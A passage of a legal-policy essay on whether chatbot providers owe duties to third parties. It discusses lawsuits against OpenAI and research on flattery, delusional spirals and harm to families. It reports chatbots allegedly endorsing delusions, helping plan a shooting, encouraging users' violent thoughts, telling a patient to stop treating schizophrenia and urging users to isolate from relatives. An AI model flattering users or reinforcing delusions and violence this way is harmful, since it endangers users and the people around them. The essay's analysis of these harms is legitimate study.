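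A chatbot has more in common with the radio contest than with the film. It talks to one person, responds to what he has just said and can continue for months. But ChatGPT is accused of telling Soelberg what to believe, not of telling him to do something, as the station did when it told listeners to race to a place. If a court requires incitement, his mother's estate will probably struggle unless the unpublished chats contain something worse. Gates has a better chance of overcoming a First Amendment defense if he can prove that the chatbot wrote a plan for killing him. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeal court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher of a manual for hired killers from a suit by the victims' relatives. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it meant to assist murderers, which OpenAI would certainly deny.

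The first ruling on whether AI providers owe duties to third parties may come from Florida, where a widow has sued OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, Law360 reports. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

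Claimants are also watching the social media cases. In March 2026 a Californian jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction after her lawyers presented it as a product design problem, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. The trial court refused to overturn the verdict. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner says the court found that the US Supreme Court's decision protecting platforms' editorial judgments had left open whether platforms can be liable for harmful design features. Meta expects to win on appeal. Endless scrolling is easier to separate from speech than a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, so the trial court's ruling helps claimants such as Adams's estate only if a court accepts that a way of talking can be a design feature.

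## The case against a legal duty to third parties

Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida in May 2026 over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which her husband, Tiru Chabba, died. Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, has pleaded not guilty to two counts of murder. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, Joshi alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She says OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when the police may need to investigate. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed a separate suit in August.

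### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI has told the Florida court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360. The first defence would fail if an employee had read and understood the conversations, but the second could still succeed under the general no-duty rule.

Joshi could answer the first defence by saying that ChatGPT had processed every message. Courts usually treat an employer as knowing what its employees learn at work, but a chatbot is not an employee. If processing a message counted as knowing about it, OpenAI would "know" of every threat, joke and piece of fiction that its hundreds of millions of users had typed. OpenAI is probably right that knowledge should require a person at the company to have been aware of the danger, but that makes it important to ask why nobody there was aware of it.

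OpenAI cannot claim ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its staff reviewed and banned the attacker's first account, so it relies more on arguing that it owed no duty. In a motion filed in early December 2026, it denied having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies on a TechCrunch report. The wording is close to California's statute on therapists and gives OpenAI a second defence if the attacker had named no identifiable victim.

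OpenAI also wrote that more than 10,000 of the messages did not mention the school or any of the plaintiffs, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. A few other messages could still have mentioned them. An amended complaint, filed two days after the date EconoTimes gives for the motion, alleges that the chatbot sent its last message on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

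OpenAI says ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of the attacker's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This is useful evidence against the claim that the chatbot encouraged her, but a lawyer for the families could reply that someone should have reviewed the account after so many refusals. The court will hear the motion on February 11, 2027.

OpenAI separately argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, an argument that does not deny a duty. It rests partly on the claim that the province's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state," Weichel reports. The province has weakened that claim by choosing to sue in California.

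OpenAI can voluntarily report some users and still deny a legal duty without contradicting itself, just as someone who often helps strangers is not obliged to help all of them.

### Volokh's warning about surveillance

Those defences mainly protect OpenAI. Eugene Volokh's objection concerns the users, and it would apply even if every provider could easily afford damages.

Volokh (2014) argued in *Tort Law vs. Privacy* that negligence law can push companies to gather sensitive information, watch people and disclose what they find. A precaution is roughly reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. A jury could hardly call a company careless for not monitoring users when monitoring was expensive, but it might as monitoring gets cheaper, even though users value their privacy as much as before. Users bear the loss of privacy, not the company, and Volokh thinks legal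 claims for privacy violations do little to counter this pressure. Governments can also obtain what companies collect. His example is PRISM, which the US National Security Agency used to obtain data from internet companies.

Refusing to extend *Tarasoff* would not remove this pressure. Volokh, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy, calls the therapist's duty unusual because it applies to someone who has not contributed to the harm. But ordinary negligence law already requires care from anyone who supplies something that helps another person do damage, such as someone who lends a car to a reckless driver. Carmakers also supply cars, so Volokh worries that the law could require cars to report drunk drivers. He concludes that courts or legislatures may have to prevent existing law from requiring such surveillance.

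Making providers liable only for harmful acts might not spare them a duty to monitor users. In the Adams case, the obvious remedy is a chatbot that does not endorse delusions, which wouldn't require anyone to read users' conversations. Joshi also says the chatbot helped cause the shooting, but the safeguard she wants would bring users to the attention of the police. A court that allowed her claim would have to decide whether better answers would have been enough. If a jury could also blame OpenAI for failing to alert the police, providers would have the duty to monitor that supporters of the harmful-act theory hoped to avoid.

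Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Reverse Spider-Man Principle* that making a company legally responsible for its customers' conduct also gives it a reason to investigate and police them. In the early 1900s, some American prosecutors wanted telephone and telegraph companies to cut off suspected bookmakers. One court refused because "common carriers are not the censors of public or private morals." In 1999, New York's highest court likewise held that an email service was not liable for allegedly defamatory messages its users had sent, even though the service could legally have blocked them.

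The closest of his examples to the delusion case is *Gill v. New York City Housing Authority*, in which a tenant sued over an attack by another tenant who had a mental illness. The court rejected the claim because liability would have required the authority to track every tenant with a psychiatric condition and consult a "crystal ball" about who might become violent. The court expected that the authority would protect itself by evicting those tenants. A chatbot provider liable for harm done by deluded users might similarly close the account of anyone who mentioned psychosis or hearing voices. Most of those people would never hurt anyone, and some would lose a chatbot that had been urging them to see a doctor.

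Volokh admits that some courts do hold landlords responsible for dangerous tenants. He also accepts that doctors and employers have power over people partly because they are responsible for them. But he argues that we should decide whether we want a company to have that power before we make it responsible.

The analogy with telephone companies is weak because a telephone company carries a conversation between two people, whereas a chatbot writes half of the conversation itself. Large providers also already scan messages and ban users, so a duty would not turn a neutral carrier into a censor. Volokh's partial answer is that a company with no legal responsibility has good reasons to police lightly. Policing costs money, mistakes bring bad publicity, and competitors can advertise that they leave customers alone. Once the law requires policing or the public demands it, those restraints weaken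 and the company hires people whose jobs depend on finding more to police. OpenAI's growing list of safety measures fits that prediction, although it also fits the simpler explanation that the attacks shocked the company.

A legal duty to third parties could give providers a lot of power over their users, as a request in the California stalking case shows. The woman whose former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false reports about her asked a judge to make OpenAI cut him off, prevent him from opening new accounts and tell her if he tried to use the service, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026). She says she is in immediate danger, but OpenAI could not reliably keep him out without checking the identity of everyone who opens an account. He might also need the service for work, and she would get reports about his use of it. A judge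 can weigh these concerns for one man whose conduct is before the court, but a provider trying to avoid lawsuits would be making similar decisions about thousands of people without a hearing.

### The freedom to confide and to leave

The argument from autonomy is strongest in the marriage case. A husband may tell his troubles to a friend, a priest or a chatbot without asking his wife, and he may end his marriage for a bad reason. If he spends more time with a friend who dislikes her, that friend has no legal duty to consider her interests. A duty to the wife would make a provider responsible for protecting a relationship that her husband is free to leave.

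The same duty could do serious harm in another home. Suppose a woman's husband controls her money and has hit her. She asks a chatbot whether this is normal. It says that it isn't, tells her she deserves better and explains how to reach a shelter. She confides in it for months, then leaves with the children. The husband could say, almost exactly as the wife does in the marriage case, that a chatbot criticised him, his spouse left, and he lost her company and part of the household's income. In both cases the provider has heard only one side, and its staff cannot reliably tell which spouse has been cruel.

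If the duty required providers to notify a spouse, they would have to tell a violent man that his wife was planning to leave, which may be when she is in most danger. A duty to stay neutral about the marriage would be less drastic, but the chatbot might then suggest couples counselling to a woman who needed protection from her husband. Even a duty that only allowed the husband to claim damages afterwards would give him a reason to demand her conversations as evidence. Judge Corley's refusal to keep all the Tumbler Ridge conversations secret shows that private chats can become public in a lawsuit. A court would probably protect a living abuse victim's privacy more carefully than a dead attacker's, but she would have to oppose her husband in court to get that protection.

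The husband in the marriage case may not have chosen freely if, as a supporter of a duty could argue, the provider designed the chatbot to flatter him and keep him talking. That would be a good reason to let him complain about the design, but it does little to justify giving his wife a claim that he does not want anyone to bring. If he is happy with his decision, her lawyer would have to persuade a court that he does not know what he wants.

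Autonomy is a much weaker defence in the delusion case. According to Courthouse News, Adams's estate says ChatGPT built her son's ideas into "a universe that became Stein-Erik’s entire life," with him as "a warrior with divine purpose". His freedom to choose a confidant did not entitle him to endanger his mother, and people cannot exercise much autonomy when they falsely believe someone is trying to kill them.

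The line between attachment and delusion will sometimes be hard to draw. The husband in the marriage case calls a chatbot his girlfriend, and his wife might well say he is deluded. Asking what the false belief is about would help. A man who thinks his mother is spying on him may attack her, but the belief that a chatbot loves him doesn't by itself give a man a reason to attack anybody, though he may neglect his family or, as in the allegations about Jonathan Gavalas, harm himself.

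Minors are different because parents already have legal authority over a child, including some say over whom the child confides in. A duty to involve a parent would therefore not override an adult's choice. But a child may be writing about a violent parent, and an automatic alert could then be as dangerous for her as for the woman planning to leave her husband.

The man in the violence case has no right to carry out his plan, but he has some interest in talking about it privately. That interest matters because most people who say such things do nothing. It is a reason to limit when a provider reports someone, but not for the law to ignore every threat.

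### What a duty based on knowledge would reward

A narrow duty to act on threats that employees have read would avoid many of these problems, but it would give providers a reason to stop reading users' conversations.

If a provider's duty depended purely on what it knew, a provider that prevented some attacks could be liable while one that prevented none would owe its victims nothing. For example, two chatbot providers might each have ten users who are going to attack someone. The first pays reviewers, who find six of these users, report four to the police, and misjudge the other two. The police stop all four, but six attacks still happen, and the victims of two can show that the provider knew about the danger. The second provider employs no reviewers. All ten attacks happen, but it has no duty to the victims because it did not know about the danger.

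In Florida, OpenAI can argue that it did not know. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, its safety team flagged the account and discussed it, which has given the families their best evidence. A lawyer at another company could conclude that it is safer to avoid such discussions, or at least not to write them down.

American law has discouraged moderation before. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, an online service that did not review what people posted, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it knew nothing about. Four years later a state court treated Prodigy, another online service, as a publisher, largely because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove that penalty for moderating. It would be strange to recreate the penalty for chatbots, although Congress removed it by giving online services a broad immunity that many people now regret.

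Lior makes the usual reply that courts can refuse to accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse. The US Supreme Court set out a demanding version of this rule in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A provider that lost a lawsuit and then told its staff to stop opening flags for violence could easily meet that test.

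It is less clear whether a provider that had never built a flagging system would be liable. Every large provider knows that some of its users are dangerous. If that general knowledge is enough, the wilful blindness rule becomes a duty to monitor everyone, which is what Volokh feared. If it is not enough, a provider can avoid liability by never learning anything about a particular user. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a case about counterfeit jewellery, a federal appeal court held that eBay was not liable merely because it knew some sellers were dishonest, but that it could not ignore particular sellers it had reason to suspect. Applied to chatbots, that approach would cover repeated flags that nobody opened. It would also cover the stalking victim's case if, as Bloomberg Government reports she alleges, OpenAI had already deactivated the man's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. It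 would not cover a provider that decided from the start not to look for dangerous users.

Anyone who fears a user can partly close that gap by writing to the provider, which then has a specific warning even if it has no filters. But this only helps people who know that they are in danger and which chatbot the user talks to. Suzanne Adams had never heard of the conspiracy, so she could hardly have written to the provider about it.

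The incentive not to monitor users is also weaker than the ten-user example suggests, because companies face pressures besides liability. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since the first lawsuits because newspapers, governments and its own staff also care about what it misses. The maker of a small companion app that few journalists write about faces less of that pressure.

### Encrypted and local models

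Some chatbots are built so that the provider cannot read the conversations. Encryption can hide a message between two people from everyone in between, but a chatbot has to process readable text to answer it. But a company can run the model on hardware that its own employees cannot inspect, and delete the text afterwards. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works roughly like this.

A court should hesitate to treat encrypting conversations as wilful blindness. Encryption protects users from hackers, curious employees and governments, and a company could want that protection regardless of lawsuits. If internal emails showed that the company adopted it to avoid learning about threats, the case would be harder, but other users would still benefit from the encryption. Lior expects that a duty would lead providers to make conversations inaccessible except when software flags them.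 Under this compromise, humans could still review the most alarming chats, though users would have to trust the software not to flag too much.

Even on sealed hardware, the provider can decide how the chatbot behaves. It can train the model not to endorse paranoid beliefs and run a filter inside the sealed system that blocks an answer or suggests a crisis line without alerting any employee. A duty to design the chatbot carefully would therefore work much as it does elsewhere, although a duty to report users would be nearly useless on such hardware.

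A duty to protect binds nobody when a user downloads an openly available model and runs it on a personal computer. The model's maker sees none of the conversations and has no account to close, so it is not a provider in the sense used here. Because the maker trained the model, a victim could still argue that its answers were dangerous by design. But users can retrain the model or remove its safeguards, and the maker would have a good defence if the harmful answer came from a version someone else had altered.

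A strict duty on ordinary services might drive dangerous people to models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI says that the Tumbler Ridge attacker complained about its newer, more cautious updates and wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. That shows how easily someone can switch, but not that she moved to a model nobody could monitor. The Florida man who described killing his former girlfriend kept using ChatGPT although OpenAI had said publicly that it might report threats. People in a rage or a delusion may not read privacy policies. The possibility of switching therefore reduces the value of a duty to report, but probably much less than if every attacker planned carefully.

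### Which duties survive

The arguments against a duty are strong enough to reject two of the proposals. A general duty to monitor every user would give companies the policing role that Volokh describes, and it would not cover encrypted or local models. A duty to protect a spouse from losing a marriage would limit the other spouse's freedom to leave, and an abuser could use it as easily as a deserted wife could.

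These objections are much weaker against a duty to act on a serious threat that an employee has read and found credible. Such a duty requires no new surveillance, and a user's autonomy doesn't include a right to attack a former girlfriend. OpenAI may still defeat a claim in California by showing that it lacked control over the user or that no victim was identifiable. The incentive argument supports combining the duty with some penalty for ignoring flags, since otherwise the most careful companies would carry most of the liability.

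These arguments barely weaken the case for a duty not to cause physical injury through the chatbot's own answers. Having no duty to warn is not a defense to an allegation that ChatGPT helped to plan a shooting. In *Garcia*, the federal judge in Florida found that the mother had properly alleged a duty of care because the companies had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing Character.AI to the public, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. That was an early ruling about a user's death and does not bind the judge in Joshi's case. But a duty that comes from creating a risk can extend beyond the user, as the ruling against the radio station in *Weirum* shows. Volokh's concern still limits the remedy, but courts can require safer answers without also requiring the provider to report the person who asked.

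The father in the delusion case therefore keeps his best claim, and the former girlfriend in the violence case keeps a narrower, less certain one. The wife in the marriage case has no claim, however much she and the children have lost.

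## How much harm reaches partners, parents and children

It is hard to say how many real households resemble the marriage case. Researchers have studied chatbot users much more than the people who live with them, so most evidence about partners and children is secondhand.

### What users say about their relationships

The most direct evidence about couples comes from *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), a US survey of 2,431 adults aged 18 to 30 in committed relationships, whether dating, engaged or married. About 15% said they often chatted with an AI companion that acted like a committed romantic partner. Married people were more likely to say so (17%) than people who were dating (13%).

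The survey company Qualtrics recruited the respondents from its panels and set quotas for sex, region and race. The researchers dropped people who failed attention checks or kept choosing the same extreme answer. They used established questionnaires on satisfaction, stability and communication to measure the quality of each relationship.

They then compared heavy users with everyone else in the sample, including people who used AI companions occasionally. Heavy users, who made up 9% of the sample (roughly 220 people), often chatted with an AI companion and often roleplayed with one romantically or sexually. After adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance, the researchers estimated that 28.2% of heavy users had a highly stable relationship, compared with 42.4% of the others. An estimated 73.9% of heavy users and 82.4% of the others had high-quality communication.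 But heavy users were more likely to be highly satisfied with their relationship (56.9% versus 49.3%).

The report's best-known figure is that regular use "lowered this likelihood by 46%", meaning the likelihood of a stable relationship. The 46% is a difference in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The odds of a highly stable relationship were about 0.74 (42.4 to 57.6) for the comparison group and about 0.39 (28.2 to 71.8) for heavy users, which is 46% lower, allowing for rounding. The likelihood itself was 14 percentage points lower, or about a third. The report has no count of break-ups, although its summary refers to an "increased likelihood that couples will break up or divorce".

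The survey also cannot show which came first, because the researchers questioned each person only once. A chatbot may have drawn some people away from their partners, while others may have started using one because the relationship was already failing. Something else, such as depression or a job in another city, could have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use, and the researchers did not adjust for either. They also surveyed only people in a relationship, so they would have missed anyone whose partner had left over a chatbot, unless that person had since found a new partner.

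When the researchers looked at the individual questions, they found the higher satisfaction only for physical intimacy. Heavy users also reported more sex with their partners, more masturbation and more pornography use. Willoughby and colleagues suggest that chatbots produce a "fragile satisfaction" by letting people avoid difficult conversations. That is possible, but the same answers would fit people who simply have a stronger interest in sex and feel less settled with one partner.

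Both sponsors promote marriage. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University describes its work as strengthening family and religion, and the Institute for Family Studies says its mission is to strengthen marriage and family life. The researchers published the satisfaction result even though it does not suit that message, and they acknowledge that the direction of cause is unclear. But they still state in a summary heading that secret soulmates "decrease the stability of real-life relationships". Some figures also differ within the report. In the summary, 50% of users wish their partner behaved more like their AI companion, while in the body, 60% of frequent users do. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*, an article by three of the researchers, repeats the 46% figure without explaining that it refers to odds.

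Among regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about the AI companion, and another 25% said their partner knew only part of it. Of the frequent users who had not told their partner everything, about half thought the partner would disapprove. These are users' guesses about what their partners know and would feel, because the researchers did not question the partners.

### How common is romantic use?

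The 15% figure is probably towards the high end. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a US survey from May 2026 in which 27% of adult internet users had used a chatbot for a social or personal purpose in the past six months. That category includes people who only wanted to be entertained. Only 9% of the 27% had used a chatbot for romantic chat, which is about 2.4% of adult internet users.

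The estimates differ partly because of the ages surveyed and partly because of how the questions were worded. Young adults use chatbots for personal purposes more than older people do, but age alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 2.4% and 15%. Willoughby and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. Even the lowest estimate represents millions of Americans, though we can't tell from it how many of them have a partner or children at home.

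### What users tell each other

Hiding an AI companion from a partner appears less common on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts. In 4.1% of posts, the writer had a human partner who knew about the AI companion. Another 0.7% described hiding it from a partner, and 1.1% described replacing human relationships with AI. Among the posts that made clear whether a partner knew, about one in seven described hiding the AI companion, compared with the 30% of regular users in *Secret Soulmates* whose partners knew nothing.

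The forum's posts probably understate the harm. The researchers could get only top-ranked posts from Reddit, and members of a forum that exists to support AI relationships are likely to favour happy stories. Someone who gave up a chatbot after it damaged her marriage has little reason to stay and write about it. A man hiding one from his wife may not want to mention her, even under a pseudonym. The researchers also counted posts rather than people, and they put 72.1% of posts in a category that combines single people with those who mentioned no partner, so the figure does not show that most members are single.

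The classification was rough too. When the researchers repeated it with a second language model, the two models agreed only moderately.

Even so, the posts show how differently human partners can react. One user wrote that their husband "is not jealous" and welcomed the change he saw. Another was torn between their boyfriend and an AI companion called Cipher after the boyfriend said he was no longer comfortable with it. Researchers interviewed 13 users for *Large Language Lovers* (2026). Five had human partners, and only one of those five had kept the AI relationship secret from a spouse. People who agree to an interview about their AI companion are probably more open about it than most users.

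### Flattery and apologies

The husband in the marriage case began by asking a chatbot how to handle quarrels. Experiments have tested something close to this. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only posts whose writers the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

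The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the same forum and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or criticised it. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that challenged them.

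In all three experiments, people who received the flattering replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. This willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the two experiments with imagined conflicts and 10% lower in the one with real conflicts. The 10% difference is modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale, but it followed a single short conversation. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of the letters from people who had been challenged contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those from people who had been flattered.

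This is the strongest causal evidence that a chatbot can affect people who never use it, because the researchers decided which replies each person would see. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which suggests how the effect works. Ifländer and colleagues list "sycophantic triangulation" among the harms to third parties. Family therapists have long used "triangulation" to mean bringing an outsider into a quarrel to avoid settling it.

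But a missing apology is much less serious than a divorce and may never lead to one. The researchers measured intentions and letters soon after the conversation, and someone who refuses to apologise at first may well do so a few days later. They did not ask the other people in these conflicts what happened next, and not all of the conflicts were with partners or relatives.

The experiments compared people who got approval with people who got criticism, so they don't show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than no advice. The researchers had considered neutral replies, but found that people often read them as agreement. In one experiment they told half the participants that the reply came from a person, and flattery had much the same effect on them as on the rest. A friend who always takes the husband's side might therefore do as much damage to a marriage as a chatbot does. But a friend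 is probably less available late at night, and the models in the first part of the study approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did.

An apology is not always the right outcome, either. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's users had already judged the participant to be at fault. Nobody made that judgment about the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologize.

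### Delusions and the people nearby

AI-associated delusions are false beliefs that arise or deepen during intense chatbot use. The term is not a formal diagnosis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines how such conversations unfold. The mainly Stanford-based team collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists.

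A language model labelled every message, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels. They found flattery in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, but people already planning a long conversation may also be more likely to turn romantic. If romance did prolong the conversations, a family would lose more of the user's time as the attachment grew.

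Two researchers also confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged them in only 16.7%, according to one of the paper's charts. The paper's text gives 17% as the rate of encouragement, which looks like a mix-up with the rate of discouragement. Either rate is alarming, but it comes from 82 messages by at most 19 people, and the targets were not necessarily relatives. In the example the researchers describe, the user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend.

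Most of those conversations took place on the now-retired GPT-4o, but *DelusionEval* (2026) found that current chatbots still showed the behaviours linked to delusions. It tested them on 677 conversations built from the transcripts of 18 people who had been through such a spiral.

Studies like these begin with people who have already been harmed, so they cannot show how often harm happens. In 2026, researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto instead used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was higher when people talked about their relationships. Some of the patterns they describe would directly concern a third party, such as a chatbot endorsing a user's story of persecution or passing a firm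 moral verdict on someone who is not there to reply. But a risky conversation does not always lead to harm, and the researchers could not see what users did after logging off.

Psychiatrists have also begun to report cases. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. Doctors can assess a patient's symptoms in a way that a support group cannot. Still, we can infer little about how many relatives were affected from 38 patients in a large collection of notes.

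### What relatives report

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) draws on accounts written by chatbot users and people close to them. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collected the accounts through an online form. The researchers, most of them at King's College London, analysed 185 of these reports. Users wrote 95, and the other 90 included 40 from parents, siblings or other close relatives and 27 from current partners.

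Clinicians read each of the 185 reports and judged that 102 described delusions. In about half of those, the chatbot had allegedly validated the false beliefs. Four of the 185 reports described a suicide, while 56.8% described social isolation, 33.0% the breakdown of a relationship and 16.8% the loss of a job.

Partners, relatives and friends described much more damage than users did. The published figures imply that about 48% of their reports mentioned a relationship breakdown, compared with about 19% of users' reports. The gap was even wider for isolation, at 54 percentage points.

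There are several possible reasons. A person with a delusion may not notice that his family relationships are breaking down, or may blame his family for the break. Relatives may also write to a support group only when things have become very bad. The form may have contributed, because it asked relatives directly whether the user had withdrawn from real-world relationships. And a wife whose husband has left may find it easier to blame the chatbot than the marriage.

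Morrin and colleagues are careful about what they claim. Nobody verified the reports, and the people who sent them had chosen to report harm, so the reports don't show that a third of heavy chatbot users lose a relationship. But they do make it hard to dismiss family harm as a few newspaper stories. They also show the kinds of loss that partners and parents describe, which researchers can look for in a better sample. Two of the researchers have received funding from OpenAI for other work, and the head of the support group is also an author, so the team has ties to both sides.

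Only five of the 185 reports described harm to other people, and the clinicians often disagreed about which reports belonged in that category. Persecutory beliefs, like the one about the mother in the Adams suit, appeared in about a third of the reports with delusions. Grandiose beliefs were more common. Someone who thinks he has made a great scientific discovery may exhaust his family and spend its savings, but he has less reason to attack anyone than someone who thinks his relatives are plotting against him.

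*Lost in Delusion* (2026) collects several press accounts, which add detail that a survey cannot capture. In one, a relative describes a woman whose schizophrenia had long been under control. She stopped taking her medication after a chatbot told her that she "wasn't actually schizophrenic", and her family was waiting for a relapse. In another, a chatbot encouraged a person with bipolar disorder to cut off the people who were trying to help. In a third, a chatbot reportedly advised a man to end all his social ties. If these accounts are accurate, the chatbots not only took up relatives' time but also undermined the people best placed to notice that something was wrong. However, journalists tend to choose the most striking cases, and a relative may not have seen the whole conversation.

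### Children and custody

There is even less evidence about children. The Human Line Project's form let relatives tick "divorce" and "loss of child custody" as harms, and the clinicians looked for both when they read the reports. But it is hard to tell from a report of lost custody how much the chatbot contributed. A judge who moves a child away from a parent in a psychotic crisis is responding to the parent's condition, which may have had several causes. To separate those causes, a researcher would need the court file, the parent's medical history and the chats.

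Most of what this research reports about children comes from adults. One parent on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI described telling two children about an AI boyfriend called Drake. The older one stared, and the younger one asked to join in. The parent presents this as a funny story, but the children might describe it differently. A small child would also find it hard to compare life before and after a parent began spending every evening with a chatbot.

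Sometimes the user is a child and the parents are the third parties. In 13 of the 185 reports Morrin and colleagues studied, the user was under 18.

Harm that builds slowly is also hard to find in chat records. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, half of the chat histories with usable dates covered no more than a few hours. A husband who drifts away from his family over six months would leave little trace in a record that short. And a transcript shows the household only as the user describes it.

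### Families that benefit

A chatbot can also help a user's family. In the Elon University survey, 29% of people who used chatbots for personal purposes had discussed problems in their personal relationships, and nearly four in ten found chatbots helpful with romantic or sexual problems. One respondent had asked how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson. Another had described a troubled relationship and asked, "what did I do wrong?" An honest answer to that question may also help the partner.

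Only 6% of respondents said that their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking to others, and 59% would rather talk to friends and family than to AI. But 35% said that their chatbot agreed with them too much. The people this influences most may not notice it, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair.

On the Reddit forum, 3.1% of posts described better relationships with other people and 2.0% described damaged ones. The forum is skewed towards happy stories, so this small difference means little. Some individual accounts are still persuasive. One user was tapering off alcohol with an AI companion's help, which could matter a great deal to anyone they lived with. Another mentioned reading posts by people whose AI companions had helped them escape abuse.

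Family members probably also benefit when a chatbot improves the user's mental health. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more after using a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list. A less depressed parent is probably easier to live with, though that is an inference from the user's recovery. The trial also tested a chatbot built for therapy, so it is weak evidence about one that plays a girlfriend.

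### What better evidence would require

A more convincing study of couples would question both partners before either began using an AI companion, then follow them for several years. It would record separations as well as feelings, and compare the couples with similar ones who never used a companion. Providers could make such research much easier because they know when people started using their chatbots and how long they talk to them. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful incidents with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases that ended without harm. Researchers would still need to question partners, because those records would not contain the partners' accounts.

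| Harm | Best evidence | Strength of causal support | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less stable relationships and poorer communication | Willoughby and colleagues: survey of 2,431 partnered young adults | Weak; unhappy people may seek out chatbots | Partners' answers, actual break-ups, follow-up over time |
| Secrecy towards a partner | Willoughby and colleagues, with a much lower rate in the posts studied by Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Shows that it happens, not what it causes | What partners know, and how they react when they find out |
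| Less willingness to apologise or repair a conflict | Cheng and colleagues: three experiments with 2,405 people | Strong for intentions after one conversation; untested for divorce | Later behaviour, the other person's experience, a comparison with no advice |
| Isolation and family breakdown linked to delusions | Morrin and colleagues: 185 reports, half of them from people close to the user | Weak; unverified reports from people who chose to report harm | Medical records, a comparison group, rates among all users |
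| Violence against relatives | Five reports of harm to others in Morrin and colleagues, and allegations in lawsuits | Very weak as evidence of a general pattern | Complete chat logs, rates of violence among similar people who do not use chatbots |
| Lost custody and harm to children | Relatives' reports in Morrin and colleagues | Very weak | Court files, children's own accounts, measures of parenting |

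## Which family losses the law should compensate

Even if a better study proved that chatbots break up marriages, the wife in the marriage case would still have to show that the law compensates what she lost. Her husband left after months of romance with a chatbot, and she may be badly depressed, but nobody has injured her physically. Courts are much more cautious about compensating distress alone than distress that comes with a physical injury. In California she could try to claim for distress at an injury to a relative, for distress caused by a breach of a duty owed to her, or for the loss of her spouse's company. A few other states would also let her sue whoever broke up the marriage.

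### Distress at a relative's injury

Until 1968, a mother in California who watched a careless driver kill her child could not recover damages for the shock unless she had been injured or in danger herself. In *Dillon v. Legg*, a driver ran over a small girl in front of her mother and sister. The trial judge let the sister's claim continue, because she might have been in the car's path, but rejected the mother's. The state's supreme court thought this distinction made no sense and allowed both claims. It told judges to consider whether the claimant was near the accident, saw it happen and was closely related to the victim.

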